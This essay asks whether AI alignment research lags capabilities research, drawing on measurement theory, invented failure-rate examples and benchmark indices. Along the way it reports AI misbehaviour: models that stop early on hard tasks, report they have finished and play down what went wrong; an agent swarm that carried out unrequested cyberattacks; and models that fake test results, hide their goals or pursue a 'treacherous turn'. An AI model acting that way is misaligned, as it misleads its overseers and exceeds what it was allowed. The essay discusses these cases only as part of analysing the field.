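# Comparing progress in AI alignment research and AI capabilities research without a common unit

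## What is being compared, and what "lagging" can mean

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or harder ones. People who follow both fields often say that alignment lags capabilities, and some conclude that AI companies should slow down. This claim compares how fast the two fields are progressing, but nobody has a unit that measures progress in both.

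Andy Matuschak's online note *AI capabilities research seems to be outpacing AI alignment research*, last updated in July 2023, records his impression from about fifteen years of watching the two fields from outside. Alignment research had a few smallish wins, but capabilities research seemed to be moving faster. The note also relays an objection from Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its risks. He argued that if alignment were falling behind, each generation of models should be more misaligned than the one before, and nobody was seeing that. Matuschak answered that companies had probably not tried very hard to align their models until recently.

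Matuschak was judging progress by what researchers had discovered, while Barnett was judging it by how finished models behave. A company that starts to apply existing methods will ship better-behaved models even in a year when alignment researchers discover nothing, which is presumably the point of Matuschak's answer. The objection also depends on a premise missing from the note, that a more capable model takes more alignment work just to behave as well as its predecessor. Without that premise, models would get no worse even if alignment research advanced very slowly.

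Barnett made a fuller case in posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. He argued that language models of the GPT-4 generation follow instructions as people intend them, allow people to shut them down, and pursue no long-term goals unless someone trains them to. Many people around 2015, he said, had expected this to be hard to achieve. A commenter replied that the pessimists had always expected systems too weak to seize power to behave well, and quoted Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the book, a long record of increasingly safe machines ends in a "treacherous turn", when a system that has cooperated only for strategic reasons becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Barnett answered that this objection holds only if current models are pretending, and he saw no sign that they were.

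Neither side disputed the behavior. Barnett argued only that it should shift opinion somewhat toward alignment being easier, which seems fair. But the reply still matters for judging pace. If weak systems would behave well whether alignment research was thriving or stalled, we cannot tell from their good behavior which is happening.

The dispute continues in 2026, over much stronger models. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that researchers see safety falling behind while companies race to build more autonomous systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He relies mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI model probes another for bad behavior and a third judges the transcript. By that test, models from several companies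 improved a good deal during 2025. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is much more pessimistic. It draws on daily work with two of Anthropic's models, one of which Leike counts among the successes. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and played down what had gone wrong.

Both parties here judge by behavior but disagree because they sampled different behavior. The auditing model stages scenarios such as an imminent shutdown. Redwood Research describes long, unsupervised projects near the limit of what the models can do. It concedes that few people use the models this way, but thinks this explains only part of the discrepancy.

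### Where one kind of research ends and the other begins

The definitions above sort research by its purpose. A third term, safety research, includes alignment research and, depending on who is counting, also robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), protection against misuse, fairness or explainability. The terms are easy to confuse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), for instance, divides AI research and development into capabilities research and "safety and security research". Treating a figure for the second group as a figure for alignment would overstate the amount of alignment work. Much machine-learning work, such as tuning a model for one company's product, arguably belongs in neither group.

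Designing a faster chip is clearly capabilities research, and checking whether a model will deceive its developers is clearly alignment research. The standard example of work that is hard to classify is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Guzey points out in *Is AI alignment on track?* that alignment researchers who worried about humanity's survival developed the technique, and that it then turned chatbots into mass products. Before RLHF, language models rambled and followed instructions badly, so their abilities were of little use to most people.

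RLHF is alignment research by purpose, but it advances both alignment and capabilities. The gap between the two fields therefore depends on who decides how to count such advances. Guzey asks whether poor alignment is the main thing keeping companies from deploying fully autonomous agents. If it is, progress in alignment also brings powerful AI closer.

Individual failures can also be hard to classify as problems of capability or alignment. When a model skips the hardest part of an assignment and reports success, it may lack the capability to do that part, or its training may have rewarded the appearance of success, which would be an alignment failure. Redwood Research says that for many of its own examples, it is unclear how much each contributes.

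### Behind in what sense

"Alignment lags" can mean that alignment is at a lower level than capabilities on a given date, that it is improving more slowly than capabilities, or that it falls short of what is needed, regardless of its level or rate of improvement.

None of these implies the others. A ten-year-old is shorter than her father but grows faster. If a town raises its levee by a foot a year while floods rise by two feet, the town is in more danger every year.

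*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, uses all three ideas. It claims that models become more aligned as they become more capable, so the level is rising. It also claims that this improvement does not match the higher stakes that come with more capable systems, which is a shortfall. The researcher's own work aims to increase the slope of the "alignment line", which is a rate. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate intuitions and contain no data, but they show more clearly than most of the debate what someone would have to measure.

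Alignment can improve while the shortfall grows, if models are also given more to do. Suppose that a model takes 100 actions a day for its users and commits a serious lapse once in every 1,000 actions, or once every ten days. Its successor lapses once in every 5,000 actions, a fivefold improvement, but customers trust it with 10,000 actions a day. It therefore commits two lapses a day, twenty times as many. It would be accurate to report either rapid progress in alignment, based on lapses per action, or a worsening problem, based on lapses per day.

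Alignment failures can become more severe as well as more frequent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, causing little economic damage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. On this view, rising capability makes alignment fall short even if alignment never gets worse. Amodei proposes slowing capabilities down so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

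Separating these meanings resolves some apparent contradictions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), calls most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about alignment in the future. These views are consistent because his worry is about what later systems will require. Leike likewise says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce, and that aligning a system far beyond human ability remains unsolved. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, measures the shortfall in time and says we are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. That claim is compatible with every favorable test result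 from 2025. Leike and Redwood Research still disagree, however, because their dispute is about how well present models behave.

Other statements mix the meanings. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has pushed companies toward better-aligned models, and calls it an open question whether this can keep pace with gains in capability, which is a question about rates. The essay then closes by urging people to keep alignment "ahead of" capability, which suggests that alignment is ahead now. It is hard to say what observation would show which is ahead.

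A shortfall compares alignment with a requirement instead of with another field, but the requirement is no easier to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The value of safety research is then the amount by which it lowers the hazard, but the paper notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

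### Money, papers and behavior

Any meaning of "lag" requires a choice about what to count. Economists who study research distinguish its inputs, such as money and people, from its outputs, such as papers and methods, and its outcomes, which here means how AI models behave. In the 2023 exchange, Matuschak judged progress by outputs (the smallish wins) and Barnett judged it by outcomes. Matuschak replied by citing an input, the effort that companies had put in.

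Inputs, such as the number of researchers, are the easiest to find out. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an early essay in this debate, declared alignment "not on track" and cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Such a number is a good measure of neglect but a poor measure of speed, because a small group can find something as consequential as RLHF and a large one can spend years on a dead end. Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount among their proposed measures of safety progress relative to capabilities progress. Because each measure has weaknesses, they recommend combining it with others, such as surveys that ask a company's staff how much AI tools have sped up their work.

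Outputs are closer to what people usually mean by "research progress". Guzey judged alignment partly by its outputs, listing a year's results that included a method for training a model on feedback from another AI and an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the inner workings of the much smaller GPT-2. But results differ enormously in importance, and some are never applied to a model that anyone uses.

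People ultimately care about outcomes, which are also where the two fields differ most. A success can demonstrate a capability, as when a model proves a theorem. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that alignment has to establish what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying, and that no number of good answers establishes this. Capabilities researchers can usually rely on average performance, but if a model passes 99.9 percent of a safety test, the informative part is the 0.1 percent it fails.

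A model may also behave differently when it is tested. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI tools may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because hidden misbehavior makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions other problems with current evaluations. Evaluators run models with a fraction of the computing power that the models have in real use, and some benchmarks depend on expert graders whom the models have already surpassed.

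Outcomes also have causes other than research. A new model may behave better than its predecessor because researchers found a new method, because the company started using an old one, or because the model is more capable and understands its instructions better. Only the first is progress in alignment research, and a behavior score does not show which of the three caused the improvement.

### Ranks, temperatures and lengths

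Numbers also differ in how much can be inferred from them. The finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. The winner and runner-up are first and second whether they finished a second or an hour apart.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, so differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because setting zero at the freezing point of water was an arbitrary choice. In Fahrenheit the same three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but the "doubling" from 10 to 20 is now an increase of about a third.

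Length is measured on a ratio scale. The scale has a true zero, so a four-meter plank is twice as long as a two-meter plank, and the ratio is the same in feet.

Barnett's objection is about whether newer models behave worse than older ones, so it requires only a ranking of models by behavior. Saying that one field is "outpacing" the other also requires knowing how large the steps are in each field and how to compare them across fields. The type of scale therefore limits what anyone can say about relative rates.

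Because there is no common unit, people use substitutes. Benchmarks and the length of tasks a model can complete track capability across successive models, and tests for deception, sabotage and similar behavior do the same for alignment. Some researchers have checked whether these safety scores measure anything apart from general capability. Other comparisons count the papers in each field, or survey experts, who can weigh things that no test covers. Another approach is to count how many problems on published lists of open problems have since been solved. The most ambitious attempts put both fields on one scale, for example by converting safety work into a reduction in hazard.

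## Why rates on different scales cannot be compared directly

Suppose that in one year a girl grows 6 centimeters and her father gains 2 kilograms. Her number is larger. In American units, she has grown 2.4 inches and he has gained 4.4 pounds, so his number is larger. Because the order depends on the units, there is no fact about which of them is "increasing faster". Anyone who compares progress in alignment with progress in capabilities has the same problem.

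### The rescaling argument

Measurement theory, a branch of mathematics, studies what numbers can represent. The mathematician Fred Roberts, whose definition appears in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, calls a statement meaningful if no permissible change of scale alters whether it is true. *Theory of Ratio Scalability* (Narens, 1981) lists the permissible changes for each type of scale. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only multiplying by a positive number.

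Applied to the two fields, the argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: Researchers measure alignment and capabilities on separate scales, so anyone may rescale one and leave the other alone.

Premise 2: Every type of scale allows multiplication by any positive number, even a ratio scale, which is the strictest of the three.

Premise 3: If both measures are rising, multiplying one of them by a large enough number makes its rise the larger of the two.

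The fourth premise is that a claim about the fields themselves, rather than their scores on two particular scales, is meaningful only if it stays true under every permissible rescaling.

Conclusion: "Capabilities are progressing faster than alignment" is not meaningful while each field has only its own scale.

Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points in a year and an alignment score rises by 5. Tripling all the alignment scores misreports nothing, but it turns the rise of 5 into a rise of 15, so alignment now appears to be progressing faster. A common unit would prevent this reversal. If we compare a girl's growth in height with her father's, switching from centimeters to inches shrinks both numbers by the same factor, and she is still growing faster.

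In *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, Ehtibar Dzhafarov objects to the definition of "meaningful" because anyone can make an unambiguous statement meet it by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of units. For example, "The index rose by more points than the percentage of tests passed" is true or false once we know how the index assigns its points. This is correct, but the statement is still about an index and a test, and gives no reason to think that one field of research is moving faster.

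Percentage growth on a ratio scale does not depend on the unit, but it does depend on which quantity is measured. The girl grows by the same percentage whether her parents measure her in inches or centimeters, so a comparison of percentage growth passes Roberts's test. But if the side of a square grows by 10 percent a year, its area grows by 21 percent, and both figures describe the same square. Anyone comparing percentages across the two fields would first have to decide whether each field's measure is more like the side or the area.

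Scales can cause this trouble even when both rates concern the same property. *Measured Inference*, by the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, describes an example drawn from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 criticism of memory experiments. Two groups memorize letters and take two recall tests. The chance of correct recall drops by about 0.25 in group A and about 0.08 in group B, so group A seems to forget faster. But the experimenters wanted to know about the strength of the memories, and recall is only a sign of that. Mayo-Wilson gives a curve, on which stronger memories always mean better recall, that converts the same results into a loss of memory strength of 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B, which makes group B's loss the larger one. Loftus proved that the original inference is valid if recall is a linear function of memory strength, meaning that equal steps in one always match equal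 steps in the other.

Alignment tests have a similar problem. A test yields a percentage that people use to draw conclusions about a property the test does not measure directly. Nobody has shown that equal changes in the percentage correspond to equal changes in the property.

### One failure rate, several trends

In an invented example, a model's failure rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent over three years. Customers trust each new version more, so the tasks they give it rise from 100 to 400 to 1,600.

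| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Pass rate | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Halvings of the failure rate so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks given to the model | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Alignment progress is slowing if it is measured by the pass rate, which rose 5 points in the first interval and 2.5 in the second, and can rise by at most another 2.5. Progress is steady on the logarithm of the failure rate, because the failure rate halves every year and a logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps. Things are getting worse if the measure is expected failures, which double every year.

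The pass rate and the logarithm contain the same information, so which one to plot depends on the purpose. A customer with a fixed number of tasks can use the pass rate, because each point means one more task in a hundred done properly. The logarithm suits someone who thinks that halving the remaining failures is about equally hard, or equally valuable, each time. Someone who bears the total damage can use the expected number of failures, provided that a failure does about as much damage in year 3 as in year 1. That may well be false, since people tend to give better models more important work.

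The capability side has the same ambiguity. The number of tasks rises by 300 and then by 1,200, which is a sharp acceleration on a linear scale but a steady two doublings a year on a logarithmic one. Someone who plots tasks on a linear scale and alignment as a pass rate will see one field speeding up while the other stalls, but someone who uses logarithms for both will see two straight lines.

### The missing label on Barak's axis

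This problem came up in March 2026 over *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. Three of the graphs showed capabilities growing exponentially, little sign of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own long-term goals) and a society that is not getting ready for AI. The fourth, on alignment, had one line for how aligned models are and a higher, dashed line for how aligned they need to be. Its horizontal axis showed capability on a logarithmic scale, but its vertical axis had no stated scale.

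A reader asked whether that axis was linear or logarithmic. If it was linear, the dashed line implied that each tenfold increase in capability requires only a fixed number of extra alignment points. The reader doubted that fixed additions to alignment could keep up with repeated multiplication of capability. If it was logarithmic, the distance between the lines represented a ratio, and the shortfall could be much larger than it looked.

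Barak answered that the vagueness was deliberate, but that "some version of log Y axis might make sense". He wrote that when capability grows by a factor of 10, the probability of error should fall by some factor C.

Barak gave no value for C, and whether alignment is keeping pace depends on that value. Suppose that C is 5, so errors must fall by a factor of 5 for each tenfold increase in capability, but researchers cut them only by a factor of 3. After three such increases, errors have fallen by a factor of 27 instead of the required 125, and the model errs about 4.6 times as often as the requirement allows. On a logarithmic graph, the required and actual error rates appear as two straight lines that slowly diverge. If C were 2, the same research record would put alignment well ahead of the requirement.

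The reader also noticed that the graph of society's readiness did not seem to have a logarithmic axis. The alignment graph might have looked almost as bad on the same kind of axis. Barak may still be right that society's unreadiness is the worst of the news, but nobody can check this by comparing the graphs.

Barak conceded that the gap in the alignment graph "could indeed bite us", and suggested that people could narrow it by keeping AI out of high-stakes work or by investing more in safety, as happened in aviation. His earlier post *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation as about one in 16 million flights. Measured by pass rate, the invented model has covered three quarters of the distance from 90 percent to perfection in two years. But to match aviation's reliability, which most tasks don't need, it would have to halve its original 10 percent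 failure rate about 21 times, and so far it has halved it twice.

### Good products and safe superintelligence

Even if people agreed on the axis, they could still disagree about what it should measure. In the discussion of the graphs, Barak said "alignment" meant models generally following the intent of their instructions, including the policies a company writes for them. Several readers thought this was the wrong thing to measure.

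In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a reply to Barak, Leike and others, plex argues that people originally used "alignment" for the problem of building minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than humans. AI companies now use it for the easier problem of getting models to do roughly what people ask. They can make fast progress on that problem because the work is profitable and they can run an experiment, look at the result and try again. With a system that could defeat all of humanity, a failed experiment may leave nobody to try again. The system may also understand the experiment and fake the data.

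A commenter proposed two more exact terms. A model has local alignment if its good behavior carries over within a known range of conditions. It has asymptotic alignment if there is reason to be confident that uncertainty about its alignment shrinks as it does more work, including work on its own successors. Local alignment could improve every year without anyone learning whether asymptotic alignment had improved.

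Another commenter called plex's standard unreasonable. Under it, a model that will write code to break another model's safeguards is not aligned, but a well-meaning model might write such code for a researcher who needs it to build a defense. The commenter also asked for evidence that present methods would fail on more capable systems, since each generation might hold its principles more deeply than the one before. plex acknowledged not having explained why each method would fail to scale, and said that doing so might take a separate post.

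The reply shows that the two quantities can diverge, but gives little evidence about whether they do. The possibility alone is a problem for comparing rates. Behavior in products relates to the alignment of a superintelligence roughly as recall relates to memory strength in Loftus's example, except that Loftus could at least assume that better recall meant stronger memory. Barak sees the gap between observed and actual alignment as real but limited, in part because models that do not scheme can monitor one another. The critics who think that models may learn to hide their goals, or already do, accept no such limit. In their view, scores for observed behavior could rise while actual alignment stays the same or gets worse.

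### Showing that something cannot happen

The two fields also need different kinds of evidence. Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* distinguishes two asymmetries. The first is between showing what a system can do and showing what nobody can make it do, and the second is between improving the average case and limiting the worst case.

Navaie treats these as independent. A team might study the worst case by attacking a model as hard as it can, then publish only the attacks the model withstood. That team has the right target but reports only successes. Another team might search for dangerous behavior and publish an average over all its attacks, which hides the few that worked.

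Because of the first asymmetry, evidence accumulates at very different speeds. One success can establish a capability, but showing that a model almost never does something takes many tests without an instance of it. By a standard statistical rule, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in 16 million tasks would therefore take about 48 million tests without a failure. These tests would also have to be a fair sample of real use. Navaie argues that no finite amount of testing can meet that condition for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs have no practical limit.

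Hidden misbehavior also makes safety harder to measure, since a model that passes a safety test may be safe or may have recognized the test. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years while passing drug tests. Capabilities researchers seldom have to worry that a model has faked a computer-checked proof.

The second asymmetry matters for rates because an average and a worst case can move at different speeds. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested the safety of 13 models over long conversations. It sorted the risks into "mechanisms" and compared each model's overall mean with its mean on the two mechanisms where it did worst. The median gap was 0.73 points. GLM-4-9B scored 0.61 overall but −0.85 on its weakest mechanisms, while the larger GLM-4-32B scored 1.31 and 0.15. The larger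 model is therefore better by 0.70 on the overall mean and by 1.00 on the weakest mechanisms. In other comparisons, the weakest mechanisms may not improve more than the overall mean.

In practice, the two fields differ less sharply than Navaie describes. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts also cares about the worst case, and plenty of alignment research reports averages, as Navaie's own pilot study suggests. Of the ten alignment papers he examined, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers read by one person is a very small sample, but it suggests that published alignment results often lack the kind of evidence he thinks alignment needs.

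### Sums and weakest links

Even with perfect measurements of every part of alignment, researchers would have to combine them. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three ways a system's reliability can depend on individual efforts: total effort, where it depends on their sum; weakest link, where it depends on the smallest; and best shot, where it depends on the largest.

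Suppose alignment has four subproblems, such as honesty, resistance to attack, supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors, and the behavior of many agents working together. Researchers score progress on them at 60, 60, 60 and 20, and a year later at 90, 90, 90 and 20. Overall progress has risen from 200 to 290 if it is the sum of the scores, but has stayed at 20 if it depends only on the lowest one.

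Adam Mastroianni argues in *Science is a strong-link problem* that science depends on its best work, whereas food safety depends on the worst food that gets through. Capabilities research seems to depend on its best work, since a company can adopt the best known method and ignore the rest. Alignment research, as a science, may too, since one technique as good as RLHF makes up for many failed ones. But the safety of a finished system looks more like food safety, because one unguarded route to disaster may be enough. That difference alone could make the same amount of scientific progress show up faster in capabilities than in alignment.

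Engineers can arrange safeguards so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how much this reduces the risk. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10 percent of the time, which is no better than having one safeguard.

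The ten inventions therefore count as anywhere from one to ten steps of progress. If their failures are independent, each new safeguard cuts the risk tenfold and the logarithm of the risk falls in even steps, but if their failures are identical, only the first safeguard reduces the risk. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or developers unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and assigns no probabilities, so we cannot use it to determine where the field stands between the two extremes.

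*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports experiments on multi-agent systems in which every agent had the same ethical instructions. Changing only the order in which the agents spoke dramatically changed the group's decisions. If good behavior in each agent does not guarantee good behavior in the group, a score for single models measures only one component of alignment, and perhaps not the one that decides the outcome.

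Capabilities also have weak links, since a model has to get every step right to complete a hundred-step task. But people can usually let it try again and keep the best attempt, which they cannot do after an irreversible accident.

### Comparing without a common unit

A good objection to this argument is that people constantly compare things without a common unit and are often right. For example, we can know that Mozart was more creative than a bad sculptor without having a unit of creativity.

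Ruth Chang, a philosopher, draws the distinction that the objection relies on. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if there is no unit in which to measure both. Two things are incomparable if neither is better than the other, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation of that kind holds between them. Being incommensurable does not make things incomparable. We may still be able to rank them, or to say roughly how far apart they are. (Usage varies. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call things incommensurable only if neither is better and they are not equally good.)

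The rescaling argument shows that progress in the two fields is incommensurable in Chang's sense, but not that it is incomparable. A person who says that capabilities are moving faster may be making the kind of rough judgment that Chang allows.

A comparison made without a common unit still has to be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. One stick can be greater than another in length and smaller in mass, but it can't be greater without reference to some such respect. "Progress" could mean closeness to a field's own goals, the number of surprising discoveries, or the effect on the risk of catastrophe, and which field is ahead could easily depend on which of these is meant. People who disagree about whether alignment lags may therefore each be right about the respect they have in mind.

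Two things can perhaps be unequal without either being better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for such cases, the small improvement argument. If neither field clearly moved faster in a given year, we can ask whether one more modest alignment discovery would have put alignment ahead. It would have if the fields had been exactly level. Most people would presumably still hesitate to say that alignment was ahead, which suggests that the fields were not level. Chang says that such things are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think that words such as "better" are vague, as "bald" is. On either view, failing to show that alignment lags does not show that it is keeping pace.

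### Which comparisons survive

Some comparisons need no common unit. The simplest is whether each measure is rising or falling. If capabilities rise while alignment falls, no permissible rescaling can turn the fall into a rise, even on scales that give only the order. Barnett's point that newer models were not behaving worse was about direction in this sense, which is partly why it was so hard to dismiss.

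We can also compare changes of pace within each field without a common unit. On an interval scale, this year's step can be compared with last year's, so it would be meaningful to find that capabilities had doubled their yearly step while alignment's stayed the same. But someone first has to give a reason for treating a particular scale as the interval scale, because progress on the invented failure rate was slowing on one scale and steady on another.

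Dates depend less on the choice of scale than rates do. Suppose experts name a level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and a level of alignment that would make such a model safe. We can then ask which level researchers will reach first. Stretching either scale moves the level and the scores together, so the dates do not change. However, the order of arrival does not show which field is progressing faster, because a field could arrive second if it started later or had further to go. The comparison also requires someone to name both levels, and nobody knows how to do that with any confidence for alignment.

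In the invented example, the rates can also be compared directly. Tasks grow fourfold each year while the failure rate only halves, so we can say that alignment is not keeping up. The comparison works because multiplying the number of tasks by the failure rate gives the number of failures, a common unit in which one doubling of tasks exactly cancels one halving of the failure rate. Researchers who try to express both fields in terms of risk are looking for a similar unit on a larger scale.

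Without a common unit, the strongest evidence that one field is progressing faster would be that it leads on every reasonable measure. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a race between two cross-country teams in which the officials record only the finishing order. Places do not measure time, so comparing the teams' average places would prove little about their average times. But if every runner on one team beat every runner on the other, the winning team must also have the faster average time.

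Much depends on which rescalings count as "reasonable." If any rescaling counted, no field could lead on all of them, as the tripled alignment scores showed. So people have to agree in advance on which measures to exclude, and why. Agreement among the remaining measures would then be impressive, because safety tests can disagree even about a single field. *DeepSight* (2026) compared language models that reason before answering with models that do not, using six categories of safety. The reasoning models scored slightly higher on network and content safety (0.78 against 0.76) but lower on algorithm safety (0.63 against 0.69), which concerns a model's robustness.

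## Capability scores across successive models

Most evidence that capabilities research moves fast comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models. Raw benchmark scores are a poor guide to speed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, the best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored less than 4 points higher than GPT-4. The slowdown came from the test rather than from stalled research, since about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

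Researchers look for measures that stay useful longer than any single test. They combine many benchmarks into an index, estimate the length of the tasks a model can finish, or measure how accurately it predicts text. All three measures show improvement, but at different speeds and with different turning points.

### One number from many benchmarks

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its method comes from a paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and applies item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who took different exams.

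Epoch starts from a table of models and benchmarks with many empty cells, because nobody runs every model on every test. It assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. As C rises above D, the score approaches 100 percent, and the steepness a determines how quickly. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a, for all models and benchmarks at once, that best reproduce the scores in the table.

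Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a steepness of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73 percent, which puts it at 150. Model B takes only the hard one and also scores 73 percent, which puts it at 170. A and B took no benchmark in common, but other models took both, and their scores show how much harder the hard one is.

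The formula also corrects for scores flattening near the top of a test. On the easy benchmark, models with capabilities of 150, 170 and 190 score 73, 95 and 99 percent, so equal increases in capability raise the score by 22 points and then by 4. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 score almost the same on MMLU but are 11 points apart on the index.

Epoch could add 100 to every capability and difficulty without changing any predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D. It could also double them all if it halved every steepness. The zero point and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 15 percent higher, but it would be 67 percent higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, so the percentage doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. The gap between GPT-4.5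 and GPT-5 is about 12 points on the published index and about 0.6 units in another Epoch AI presentation of the same framework.

Differences between capability scores are more meaningful, but only if we accept the formula. Suppose Epoch replaced every C with e^(C/20), did the same to every D, and rewrote the formula to match. The predicted benchmark scores would be the same, but a rise of 14 points a year would become a doubling every year, so we cannot tell from benchmark results which description is right.

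### An acceleration in 2024

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best of them have gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch's September 2026 data. The best models without this ability gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A gain of 14 points is 70 percent of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

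In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI ignored the type of model and looked for the date on which the frontier, the best score so far, began to rise at a different rate. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two connected straight lines around each one, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors. That date was April 8, 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85. Epoch then repeated this on random resamples of the data. In 90 percent of them, the rate rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the change came between March 2023 and August 2024.

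Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but every date in that range is earlier than the first reasoning model. The fitting method may explain this. Reasoning models brought a jump in scores as well as a steeper trend. In September 2024, their trend line was at about 137, compared with 133 for other models. A fit made of two connected lines can't include a jump, so the best fit changes slope early to compensate. Epoch's two later trend lines, if extended, cross in February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. April 2024 may therefore be only the point where the two fitted lines meet, rather than the date when progress sped up.

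A sudden acceleration would not be a product of the scale. The index has the same value just before and just after a bend, so any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies both slopes there by the same factor and leaves their ratio at 1.85. A gradual acceleration could be a product of the scale, because some other scale would always turn it into a straight line. In this analysis, Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one and left smooth curves for later, and 17 points are not many for telling a bend from a curve. Its fuller report of April 2026 somewhat strengthens the case for a sudden change. Epoch tried eight kinds of trend on four capability measures and found a break around the arrival of reasoning models in the index and some of the other measures.

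The company with the most capable models also changes over time. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, and the industry's trend followed whichever was ahead.

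Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, published a graph of this index with a trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph with different models included. The points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump and a lasting increase in pace have very different implications for the next few years, but it isn't always possible to tell them apart with only a handful of models.

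Individual scores are uncertain too. In Epoch's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points. By September 2026 Epoch had more results to fit, and GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. For Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model at that time, the 90 percent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. That range of 6.5 points equals nearly half a year of progress at the current rate.

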